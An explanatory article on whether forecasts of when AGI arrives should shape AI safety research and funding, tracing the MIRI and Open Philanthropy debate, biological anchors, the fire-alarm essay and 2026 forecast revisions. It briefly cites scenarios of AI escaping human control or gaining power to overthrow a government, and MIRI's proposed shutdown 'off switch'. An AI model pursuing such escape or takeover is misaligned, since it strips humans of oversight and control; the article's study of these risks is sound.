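# Should estimates of when AGI arrives change what AI safety researchers and funders do?

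## What a timeline estimate is and who disagreed about its use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. Many people who expect AGI also think it could escape human control, and AI safety researchers work on preventing that. These researchers and the foundations that fund them have to decide what to study, whom to train and how fast to spend. Since 2021 they have argued about whether those decisions should depend on when AGI arrives. One side holds that nobody can know the date early enough to plan around it, while the other has paid for forecasts and says they inform its choices.

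A timeline estimate is a probability distribution over the year in which AGI arrives. Forecasters usually quote only its median, the year by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived. The median differs from the mode, the single most likely year, which comes earlier when the distribution has a long tail of late dates. Newspapers have confused the two. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, and early in 2026 several newspapers reported that its authors had pushed back their forecast date for the end of humanity. Lifland (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, complained that the journalists had compared the old modal year with newer figures of a different kind. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

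Even a correctly reported median leaves out how the probability is spread across years. Suppose two forecasters, asked at the end of 2026, both give a median of the end of 2040. The first thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year if it has not already arrived. A constant yearly chance *h* with that median satisfies (1 − *h*)^14 = 0.5, so *h* is about 4.8%, and the chance of AGI within five years is 1 − 0.5^(5/14), or 22%. The second forecaster uses a bell curve centred on the end of 2040 with a standard deviation of four years. The end of 2031 is 2.25 standard deviations before the median, so the chance of AGI by then is about 1%. A foundation considering a programme that needs five years to produce anything could not tell these two forecasts apart from their medians alone.

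Real forecasts can have this shape. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation. In a debate with Kokotajlo hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an "intelligence explosion" (a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI) will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). The two figures concern different milestones, so they don't belong on one curve. But they fit together if Erdil sees two kinds of future, one where the loop takes hold soon and one where it stalls and the wait is long, which the 2040 median alone doesn't show.

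### Arrival, speed and danger

People arguing about timelines often conflate three questions: when AGI will arrive, how fast AI will then go from roughly human level to far beyond it (takeoff speed), and whether the result will be dangerous. A person can expect AGI in 2028 with a slow takeoff, or in 2060 with a takeoff that overwhelms everyone within a month, and neither forecast implies that the systems will treat people well or badly.

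Erdil and Kokotajlo argue about all three, but they disagree most about the loop. Erdil doubts that better AI could keep accelerating AI research for long if computing power and data stayed fixed. Kokotajlo expects AI to take over the research process within a few years and thinks a large acceleration is more likely than not to follow. Patel lists a separate crux, which is how AIs that vastly outnumber and outthink humans would treat them, and how reassuring it is that current AIs seem fairly nice.

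When AGI arrives and how fast takeoff goes are separate questions, but the answer to one can affect the answer to the other. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the best-known timeline forecast of the early 2020s, gave a simple example in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). Suppose researchers would need ten years from some point to build an AI that can do science. If they first build AIs that speed up AI research tenfold, they would need only one year. Cotra explained that this reasoning lowered her bar for what counts as a transformative system, which was part of why her dates came forward. So a forecaster's arrival date can change with their view of takeoff or with their definition of a transformative system.

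### MIRI and Open Philanthropy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit whose best-known researcher is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk. By September 2021 he was calling the situation "incredibly grim" because, in his view, the field had made almost no progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

Open Philanthropy was the funder in this dispute. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). On 18 November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving and kept its mission (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Most of the literature on timelines predates the change and uses the old name. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a long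 2022 review of the dispute, put Open Philanthropy's resources at $20 billion and guessed that this was most of the money in AI safety.

In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Cotra, then a senior researcher there, when to expect transformative AI, its term for AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her method, biological anchors, starts from the computation a human brain performs. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI of comparable power, then looked for the year when somebody could afford it, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets. The answer depends heavily on what training is compared to. It might take 10^24 arithmetic operations if the right comparison is a human childhood, but 10^41 if it is the whole of animal evolution. Cotra weighted six such comparisons and arrived at a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031,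 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, gave slightly different figures in *Forecasting transformative AI*, with more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

Yudkowsky rejected the Bio Anchors method outright. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that the method's main forecast, centred on the 2050s, "no longer seems plausible".

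In late 2021 the two camps argued at length in the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a set of largely unedited chat logs. Yudkowsky and colleagues debated Cotra, Paul Christiano (an alignment researcher who had helped with her report), and researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere. Going by the summaries on MIRI's list, six of the twelve transcripts are mainly about takeoff and the course of AI progress, and the other six are about how hard alignment is, though people sometimes cite the conversations as the great debate about timelines. The list also includes Yudkowsky's essay against biological anchors and Karnofsky's reply, which are about when AGI will arrive. None of the transcripts or essays is presented as being about whether that date should change what anybody does.

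The takeoff argument still bears indirectly on dates. Christiano defended a "soft" takeoff. On that view, researchers in 2021 already had the essential technology in GPT-3, a language model of the time, and more computing power would make it steadily more useful over the coming decades. Yudkowsky defended a "hard" takeoff. On his view, nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and whoever worked it out would probably take the world by surprise with a system that could soon save or destroy it. Forecasters could extrapolate from existing trends if Christiano was right, but if AGI depended on an idea nobody had yet had, trends couldn't show when it would arrive. This is why MIRI's summary of the hard view includes the claim that it is difficult to predict how far off AGI is.

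They also differed over what a forecast should look like. In the discussion that closed the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, one reader contrasted Yudkowsky's habit of speaking from a "mainline", a single coherent picture of the future, with the looser statements of everyone else. Christiano answered that he has a broad distribution over possible worlds, so he can put a probability on many questions that Yudkowsky dismisses by saying "the future is hard to predict". Rohin Shah of DeepMind called it a mistake to keep one hypothesis and drop the rest. The best defence of the mainline came from a commenter who said that spelling out one future in full lets a forecaster check whether the things he thinks likely can all happen together. But a funder who wants to know the chance of AGI in the next five years needs a distribution.

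A distribution also implies how much longer to expect to wait if transformative AI hasn't arrived by a given date. In her 2022 revision, Cotra gave it about a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. A reader of her post calculated that if 2036 comes without transformative AI, the chance that it arrives in the next four years is (50 − 35)/(100 − 35), or 23%. The same calculation from 2040 gives only 20% for the next ten years, so a planner who reached 2040 without transformative AI should expect a longer wait than before. A second reader found the drop surprisingly steep. A reply in its defense was that spending on AI was growing too fast to sustain for decades, so progress would slow if the boom ended without transformative AI.

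### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

Estimates have since moved much earlier, though not steadily. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, recorded an episode in July 2026 on how experts' timelines had lengthened during 2025 and then shortened sharply after AI agents began to handle long programming jobs at the end of the year. Kokotajlo's medians, as Lifland collected them, show how much one careful forecaster's estimate can change: roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by that November, 2027 by the end of 2022, and December 2030 in January 2026. (The first two are reconstructed from other forecasts he made.) Cotra's expectations also shifted, on a smaller scale. She published predictions for 2026 in mid-January, and a month later she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that those for software engineering already felt "much too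 conservative".

By November Kokotajlo had changed his estimate again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), he and his colleagues all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence was a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues attributed a speed-up of 1.7 times to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their own model had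 given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, and they don't yet know why the model was wrong. The new forecast may well be better, but such a large error within a single quarter is a reason to be cautious about relying on it.

Patel changed his mind in the same month. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. He argues from mathematics, where AI went from failing at school problems to solving famous open ones in a few years because a computer or a referee can check the answer. He thinks AI research is even better suited to this kind of progress, since laboratories mostly want to know whether a change improves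 training and care little for theory. Christiano has also changed his view. In 2021 he foresaw decades of scaling, but he now gives a one in three chance, absent any slowdown, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

Erdil remains the sceptic of this group, though he still puts the chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years at one in five. Kokotajlo puts it above one half. The case for a longer wait is that AI may improve more slowly at work that is hard to check. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin pointed out that AI is best at programming because software can be tested automatically, but that programming is only one part of AI research and the messier parts could lag by many years. METR's finding, which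 came after that recording, weakens this argument because it concerns the pace of a whole company's progress. The argument still has some force, since a company can move twice as fast and still have to wait for people to do whatever AI does badly.

Several of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Lifland and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and then call for a pause. The date therefore depends partly on what people do, including some whose work AI safety funders might pay for, so it is odd to treat a forecast date as fixed.

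### Unknowable and irrelevant

A researcher who says "timelines don't matter" may mean that no method estimates the date of AGI precisely and reliably enough to plan around. Or they may mean that knowing the date wouldn't change what they should do. Neither claim implies the other. Nobody can say when the next large earthquake will hit Istanbul, but residents would act differently if they knew. A parent with young children should write a will this month whether death is five years away or fifty, so knowing the date wouldn't change that decision.

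The two claims also need different evidence. The shifts in Kokotajlo's median estimate are evidence about the first claim, and so is the METR result that differed from the forecast of a three-month-old model. Neither is evidence about the second claim, which depends on what the options are and how long each takes to produce results.

One commenter on Cotra's 2022 post wrote that disagreements about timelines among effective altruists (members of the charitable movement that provides much of AI safety's funding) weren't "very cruxy", meaning that little else depended on them, because everyone's medians were close together. The same commenter added that it wouldn't be particularly weird for AGI to be one, ten or sixty years away. Agreement on the median does nothing to narrow that range, and if the date matters at all, learning more about it would be most valuable when the range is that wide.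 Another commenter thought that when timelines are very short, a shift of even a few years could be "action-relevant".

A probability can also guide decisions when nobody can predict a date. Engineers write building codes for earthquake zones using the yearly probability of an earthquake. A funder who is convinced that AGI is unpredictable similarly still has to choose what to fund. Starting a training programme whose first graduates will be useful in 2034 is a bet that 2034 will not be too late, and that bet has some probability of being right even if nobody states it.

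## MIRI's case for acting without a date

Yudkowsky gave the fullest version of MIRI's argument in December 2021, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, his essay against biological anchors. He wrote it as a dialogue that begins in 1988 and ends in 2020. The other speakers are characters. One shares the name of Hans Moravec, a roboticist who forecast human-level AI for about 2010, and another goes by "OpenPhil". Yudkowsky wrote all their lines, so nothing "OpenPhil" says there is evidence of what the funder believed. (Karnofsky answered for the real Open Philanthropy later that month.)

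Without the dialogue, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. AGI arrives when the computing power developers can get meets the computing power they need.
2. The amount they can get has grown steadily for decades, so people can extrapolate it.
3. The amount they need depends on how much they know about building minds. Nobody can graph the growth of that knowledge, and nobody can say how much computing power a given state of knowledge requires.
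4. Ignorance of any one of these quantities is enough to spoil the date, so nobody should expect good information about timing until AGI is close.
5. People who want to prevent a disaster therefore need a policy that "doesn't get more than two years of warning", and perhaps not even that if they aren't watching closely.

Moravec's forecast shows that a good extrapolation of computer speed can still give the wrong date for human-level AI. In *Mind Children* (1988), he used what scientists knew about the retina to estimate that a human brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. He projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by around 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive with them. Supercomputers were that fast by then, but human-level AI hadn't arrived because nobody knew what program to run on them.

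Knowledge also grows in jumps that change what computing power can achieve. Yudkowsky's example is the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how people would rate films. The winning entry in 2007 averaged the output of 107 separate models. Its designers had no standard way to improve a single model by using more computing power, as developers do now. In 1988, almost nobody expected AI to need an enormous training run, so a forecaster could hardly have estimated the cost of one.

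Cotra's report did allow for growing knowledge, by assuming that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given task every two or three years. Yudkowsky replied that if this were right, somebody could have used only the methods of 2006 and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power to play Go at a professional level. He clearly doesn't believe this, because he thinks new methods make some things possible that the old ones couldn't do at any affordable price. His invented "OpenPhil" character protests that its model fits the past well, but in place of its explanation Yudkowsky put a note saying that he couldn't predict what the funder would say.

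### How well the premises hold

The argument assumes that forecasters have to work out each quantity separately. They can instead measure what AI systems can do, or how fast the companies building them are improving, and extrapolate from that. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast of November 2026 relies on such a measurement, but it is weak support for the method, given how far off their own model had been only months before. So Yudkowsky was right to expect that forecasters would extrapolate badly, though he was wrong if he meant that they have nothing to extrapolate except hardware.

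Yudkowsky's own forecasts have missed in both directions. As a teenager in 1999, he called 2020 the most realistic date for AI to take off on its own. In his 2021 essay, he suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3's design would level off not far beyond GPT-3, but MIRI wrote in its 2024 strategy statement that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. These misses support his claim that timing is hard to predict, but they give no reason to think AGI will always come sooner than people expect.

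Yudkowsky also calls Cotra's estimate uninformative while saying that its dates are too late. The "OpenPhil" character objects that he has to choose, and Yudkowsky grants that there is "some justice" in this. He then answers that the biological calculation gives very little information about the date, and that he expects AGI sooner because of his own model of the world, which doesn't depend on that calculation. The two claims are consistent, but the second means that he has a view about the date.

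Yudkowsky declines to name a year because he thinks his stated numbers would be worse than his intuitions and that dwelling on dates harms people's mental health. Yet he concedes that his behaviour seems to reveal a probability distribution with a median "well before 2050", and he says that anyone whose actions don't reflect some such distribution must be acting incoherently. This matters to the debate about planning because anyone could then infer roughly when a researcher expects AGI from the projects that researcher chooses.

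Not knowing when AGI will arrive doesn't imply any particular date either. Yudkowsky imagines a forecaster who reasons that humans have gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI and so gives a median of another 50,000. This estimate is very confident, despite looking humble, because if the chance is the same every year, AGI has only a 1.4% chance of arriving in the next thousand years. A foundation that says it doesn't know, and then plans as if AGI were decades away, makes the same mistake by choosing a late date without defending it.

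The argument needs most care when it moves from "hard to forecast" to "plan without a date". A reader of an earlier Yudkowsky essay compared the problem to rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. The player expects to need 20 more rolls at the start, and still expects 20 more just before the roll that ends the game. The player gets no warning, through no fault of their own. But suppose the player has a job to finish that takes five rolls. The chance of finishing before a 1 appears is (19/20)^5, or 77%, with a 20-sided die, and (5/6)^5, or 40%, with a six-sided die. A sensible player would therefore want to know which die was being used, even though neither gives any warning.

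### Soares's 85%

Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, concluded in April 2021 that AI posed at least a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2070. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, thought this much too low and put the chance of AGI by 2070 at about 85%.

Soares's reasons were mostly about how far AI had already come. He thought the distance from the systems of 1970 to those of 2021 was plausibly greater than the distance still to go. Around 2006, people argued that AGI was far off because AI couldn't do things like recognise images, play Go or help programmers. By 2021 it could do nearly all of these, and the only barriers people could still name were "intangibles". Soares knew of no project close to AGI, but he wouldn't have been especially shocked to hear of one. He thought that news might come in two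 years, or ten, or twenty.

An 85% chance spread over 49 years is compatible with very different plans. If the chance is constant, it comes to about 3.8% a year. AGI would then have a 7% chance of arriving in the two years after Soares made his estimate, an even chance of arriving by about 2039, and a one in three chance of arriving after 2050. But someone whose median is 2030 and someone whose median is 2060 could both give an 85% chance by 2070. The figure is a good reason to take AGI seriously as something that will probably arrive within the lifetime of people now at university, but a donor can't use it to decide whether to fund a three-year project or a twenty-year one.

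A wide range of dates may well be the right answer. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that when well-informed people keep disagreeing about AGI for years, a forecaster who settles on a narrow range must assume that their peers' judgment is rarely better than their own. Yudkowsky's argument from ignorance leads to about the same breadth, but he would rather not write the numbers down, whereas Forethought wants the forecaster to hold a broad distribution over dates.

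### What a two-year warning implies

Yudkowsky doesn't say in the essay what a policy for two years' warning would contain. He had come closer three months earlier, when he discussed secrecy in a chat with other researchers. He argued that if AI laboratories keep publishing until a system is obviously going to scale to AGI, nearly everything a rival needs will already be public, and the rival will catch up in about three months. So he wanted DeepMind to let researchers work in closed groups without publishing, and without losing promotions for it, long before such secrecy seemed urgent.

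Secrecy is a good example of a habit worth starting without a date, because it takes years to build and would be useful whenever AGI came. But the date still affects how much is lost. A laboratory that stopped publishing in 2021 would lose five years of open research if AGI came in 2026 and thirty if it came in 2051, and thirty years might be too much to give up.

Planning for little warning could be a reason either to start slow projects or to avoid them. If warning will come at most two years ahead, a ten-year project has to begin before the warning, which is a reason to start now. But someone who thinks AGI could easily come within ten years may see the same project as a waste of money. The policy gives people a reason not to wait for a signal, but no way to choose which slow projects to start.

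Soares and Yudkowsky's preferred long-term plan raises this problem. MIRI notes that both think humanity shouldn't attempt alignment at its current level of intelligence. They would rather enhance human minds first, for instance by "uploading" them (running a copy of a brain on a computer), and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. One reader of the 2024 statement asked whether people should then work on uploading instead of on halting AI. Another replied that uploading was many decades away and extremely dangerous AI probably only a few years away. The first reader countered that a future pause in AI development might be short or fragile, so it would help to have trained uploading researchers ready when it began.

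Both readers assume that the date matters, and a simple calculation shows how much. Suppose uploading needs 25 years of work and AGI has the same chance of arriving each year. Soares's estimate of an 85% chance of AGI by 2070 then gives the work a 38% chance of finishing first. In the autumn of 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers and found a median estimate of nine years to AGI, which lowers that chance to 15%. The plan could be worth pursuing at either figure because the stakes are enormous, but it would deserve a different share of the money.

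### The fire alarm

Four years earlier, Yudkowsky had criticized the habit of waiting for a signal in "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", which MIRI's *October 2017 newsletter* (2017) announced. He began with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire and let smoke into the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke or did something about it 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody did anything, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who sat with two actors pretending not to care responded only 10% of the time.

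Yudkowsky concluded that people in the room were afraid of looking foolish. He argued that a fire alarm works because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving, even though the alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. He predicted that there would be many signs of AGI approaching but no equivalent of a fire alarm. People would be able to dispute every sign, and experts would still be saying AGI was far away when somebody finished building it.

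Part of Yudkowsky's evidence was historical. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If the people doing the work couldn't predict it, outsiders had little hope of doing so. These cases are striking, but Yudkowsky chose them because the technology surprised its inventors. Moravec's forecast would have to count as evidence on the other side.

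The rest of his evidence came from AI researchers. At a conference he heard a panel of well-known scientists agree that AGI was very far off, and asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. One said that AI wouldn't reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader needs common sense to resolve. The best result then was between 50 and 60%. Within months a paper reported about 70%, which didn't disprove the prediction but must have made it look less safe.

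A survey of 352 researchers provided similar evidence. Some were asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Others were asked when every occupation could be automated, and they gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that people were producing numbers they had no way to estimate. The evidence is weaker than he suggested, because the second group had first estimated dates for several individual jobs and may have made their last answer later to stay consistent. Still, a 77-year gap between such similar questions is hard to reconcile with careful forecasting. It suggests that these researchers had no working model of progress in 2016, though it doesn't show that nobody could build one.

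The most practical part of the essay is a test for people who say they are too uncertain to act. They imagine that everyone on Earth agrees AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, and agrees on the right policy for that situation. If acting would then feel easy, uncertainty about the date was not what stopped them. This is a shrewd point, and embarrassment probably does hold many people back. But the test ties the right policy to a particular number of years, so it can't show that the number is irrelevant.

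In the essay, Yudkowsky was answering people who said it was too early to work on alignment at all. He doubted that anybody could name work that was worth doing eventually but not worth starting now. This is a strong argument for starting, but it doesn't show how a funder with a limited budget should divide money among several things that are all worth starting.

Katja Grace, who led the survey, disputed this account of how fire alarms work. Grace (2021) pointed to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a real fire alarm was also ringing, and the person sitting with actors still stayed put. She thinks alarms work mostly because they wake people up, because the noise is unbearable, and because, in schools and dormitories, some authority has decided in advance that everyone leaves when they ring.

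Grace argued more broadly that people deal with most dangers without any alarm. Somebody mentions a smell, somebody else goes to look, and concern grows or fades as they discuss it. She thought this had happened with the ozone layer, where a small group of scientists worried first and an official American report in 1976 then seems to have led several countries to restrict the chemicals responsible. It also happened with recombinant DNA, where a few people's worry about certain experiments led to the Asilomar conference despite opposition from other scientists. Grace thought fear of embarrassment slows this process but does not stop it altogether, and she wanted people to correct for that fear.

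If Yudkowsky is right that people will remain about as uncertain as they are now until the end, nothing they learn along the way should change when they act. Grace, by contrast, expected evidence to keep arriving, which would let people decide how much they need before taking each step. She added that someone who previously thought it best to do nothing about AGI shouldn't rush to act merely because no alarm is coming.

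MIRI's later experience supports her side. Yudkowsky had predicted in 2017 that any general panic about AI would come by coincidence and rest on terrible reasoning. After ChatGPT's release, MIRI found that the public and policymakers took extinction risk more seriously than its staff had expected, and that their responses were "pretty reasonable". At a US Senate forum in 2023, the majority leader opened by asking attendees for their probability of doom. But Yudkowsky was right that no sign would settle the matter. In late 2026, Kokotajlo and Erdil look at the same AI systems and still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is close.

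Grace also observed that fire alarms exist only because people build them. MIRI proposed something similar in 2024, though not in those terms. If governments wouldn't agree to halt the most dangerous AI development, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a project or the whole field if they later decided they had to. It's clear why that would be useful even without knowing when AGI will arrive. But governments would need years to build it, so whether they finish in time depends on when AGI comes.

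### The most explicit statement

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for stopping the race to superhuman AI. A page on its companion website, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, restates MIRI's position on dates for the general public. It distinguishes easy predictions from hard ones. The physicist Leo Szilard could warn the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, but he couldn't have told it that the first bomb would be ready in six years. In the same way, people can know that dangerous AI is coming without knowing when.

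The page supports this with failed forecasts. In 2021, users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049. A year later they said 2037, and a year after that, 2033. People with excellent records in forecasting tournaments gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it won one that July. The historical anecdotes are less reliable. On this page, Wilbur Wright guesses that flight is a thousand years away, but in Yudkowsky's 2017 essay his guess was fifty years.

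These numbers show that forecasters were wrong in one direction. Someone who notices that a group's date keeps moving earlier can correct for it, which would be impossible if the errors were random. The website instead says that "We need to be able to act from a position of uncertainty", and it claims no special knowledge of the date. It says humanity "should react soon" because people may never get a clear warning in time.

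That sentence is about the strongest claim MIRI's side has made in public. It means that people shouldn't wait for a date before acting, which is a weaker claim than that a date would make no difference. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that he would love to know the timelines, and the website calls the date of the first atomic bomb "very valuable information" that Szilard couldn't have had. John Wentworth, who is not at MIRI, makes the stronger claim on different grounds in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022).

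### MIRI's changes of plan

MIRI has changed its own plans at least three times partly because of timelines. The first change was in April 2017, six months before the fire alarm essay. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), senior staff reported that they had come to think shorter timelines more likely. They cited growing investment in AI, laboratories that openly aimed at AGI, and AlphaGo's victories, which had needed fewer new ideas than they expected.

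Staff gave AGI before 2035 only a "moderately higher" probability than they had a year or two earlier, and still thought there was a medium to high chance that it wouldn't come by then. Even so, they concluded that MIRI should invest more in its relationships with existing important companies, since fewer new ones would have time to appear if AGI came soon. They also concluded that MIRI should prefer research that could produce results in time and that suited systems resembling present-day machine learning. MIRI said it had already been making both changes and would now make them faster, so the new estimate wasn't the only cause. But the estimate did affect how people spent their time. Soares, for example, handed over much of his management and public communication to do more research.

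By December, MIRI was telling donors about new lines of research and a plan to hire about ten research staff in two years, most of them software engineers. MIRI (2017) referred readers to both the fire alarm essay and the April update for the reasoning. MIRI evidently saw no conflict between saying that the date of AGI is unforeseeable and changing its plans because AGI seemed closer. The two can be consistent, since evidence that AGI is getting closer can be a reason to act even if it doesn't show when AGI will arrive.

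The second change came when that research failed. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. One reason was that they were "moving too slowly", given how far off they thought AGI might be and how hard alignment looked. He wrote that the field was working "under a deadline", and that past a certain point it was better to give up on slow work and look for something with a real chance of succeeding in time. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $4.38 million that year, so the two sides of this dispute were also funder and grantee.

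This is the clearest case of MIRI using a timeline to make a decision. Soares didn't need a precise date to drop the project. He only needed to think that AGI would probably arrive before the research was likely to succeed. But he did have to compare the time the work needed with the time he thought was left, which is the same comparison a funder makes with a forecast. If that judgement is wrong, it can end research that had time to succeed. Six years have passed since MIRI shifted its effort away from this research, about twice as long as it had spent on it. More time might not have saved the project, since Soares wasn't sure whether the fault lay in the theory, the execution or the difficulty of the subject. But if he had expected AGI much later, it would have been easier to justify trying.

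The third change made policy and public communication MIRI's priorities, ahead of research. MIRI explained in 2024 that it had grown more pessimistic about technical work having "time to bear fruit" unless governments slowed AI down. The staff poll gives an idea of the timelines behind this, with a median of nine years, a mean of 14.6, and one answer of 52. The other reason for the change was that the public's reaction to ChatGPT had made regulation look less hopeless.

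The change also shows that extra time is valuable only if people can use it. In the September 2021 chat, when somebody asked about making the public afraid of AI research, Yudkowsky wondered what good a delay of three months or two years would do if everybody died at the end of it. By 2024, MIRI's main goal was a delay long enough for people to understand far more about AI, or for Yudkowsky and Soares's enhanced humans to take over the problem.

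Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the new priorities. In a footnote to the 2024 statement, Lisa Thiergart accepted a push on policy in the short term, but thought MIRI had more to contribute through research in the medium to long term. She also doubted that regulation would achieve much in the next one to three years. She and her colleagues had the same organisation, budget and evidence to consider, but disagreed partly because they were planning for different years.

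## The funders' case that dates guide grants

A foundation has to decide whether to fund AI safety, how much to give it compared with other causes such as malaria nets, and which AI safety projects to favour. Each decision requires more detailed estimates of when AGI will arrive than the one before. To enter the field, a funder only has to think that AGI might come early enough for its money to matter. To set a budget, it needs a rough idea of how likely that is. Choosing between a fellowship for undergraduates and a grant to a team that can start work immediately may depend on the chance of AGI in the next few years.

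### The 2016 statement

In May 2016 Open Philanthropy announced that it would make AI risk a major priority that year. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, or by 2036. He was fairly but not highly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would also produce an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would produce one of at least 1%.

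Karnofsky was hardly more optimistic about forecasting than Yudkowsky. He thought the only defensible position was "one of very high uncertainty". The best survey he could find had asked AI researchers when machines would have a 10% chance of doing most human jobs as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, which fitted his own estimate, but he gave the survey little weight because he thought people had answered without much thought. He relied more on long technical conversations with three friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, about recent progress in AI and the remaining obstacles. He admitted that the three, all early-career researchers, weren't a representative sample. Most of the conversations went unrecorded, so outsiders couldn't check his estimate.

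He wrote that without the estimate, AI risk would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but it would have ranked lower. He repeated this in a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). So the estimate affected the size of the commitment more than the decision to make one.

A rough probability can be enough for this purpose. Suppose a dollar spent on AI safety does *V* times as much good as a dollar spent on the next best cause if transformative AI arrives within 20 years, and no good otherwise. AI safety is then the better choice if *V* is greater than 1 divided by the probability of arrival, which is 100 if the probability is 1%, 10 if it is 10%, and 2 if it is 50%. A funder who expects something as large as the industrial revolution might put *V* in the thousands, and would fund AI safety at any of these probabilities. A funder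 who puts *V* at 20 would fund it at 10% but not at 1%. Karnofsky's remark that AI would have stayed a focus area anyway suggests that he thought *V* was very high, or that the work would still be useful if AI came later than 2036.

### A bound instead of a date

Cotra's 2020 report gave Open Philanthropy a much more detailed forecast than Karnofsky's conversations had, and Yudkowsky attacked it for the reasons described above. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky (2021) argued that most of the attack was aimed at a claim Cotra hadn't made. Her estimate was for one very expensive route, training an enormous model with roughly the methods of 2020, and she didn't assume that developers would take it.

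Karnofsky argues that if the expensive route works, then by the time developers can afford it, somebody will probably have built transformative AI that way or a cheaper way. A new AI design could therefore make the date earlier than Cotra's estimate, but would give no reason to make it later. He called the result a "soft upper bound" on the date. It is soft because other things, such as a shortage of suitable training data, could still delay developers, and the expensive route might not work at all.

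The two men disagreed mainly about the last possibility. Yudkowsky thought the assumption that such a design could produce human-level intelligence was "not only tentative but probably false", while Karnofsky thought a slightly weaker version was "tentative and probably true", given decades to improve the methods. The evidence so far favours Karnofsky, since GPT-3's successors didn't stall.

Karnofsky was arguing mainly against people who assume that transformative AI is nowhere near and can be ignored. In an email that the economist Tyler Cowen published on Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), he compared the subject to climate science. Climate scientists have intricate arguments about quantities that nobody can estimate well. A newcomer who started with one of those arguments would be lost, but that is no reason to dismiss the broad conclusions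 on which climate scientists differ from conventional wisdom.

As of November 2021, he broadly concluded that there was a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060 and a two in three chance by 2100, though he gave slightly earlier dates elsewhere. That leaves a one in three chance that it comes after 2100 or never, but the bound does rule out being confident that it won't come this century. That is enough to settle whether a large foundation should take AI seriously, and it would make a budget of almost nothing hard to defend.

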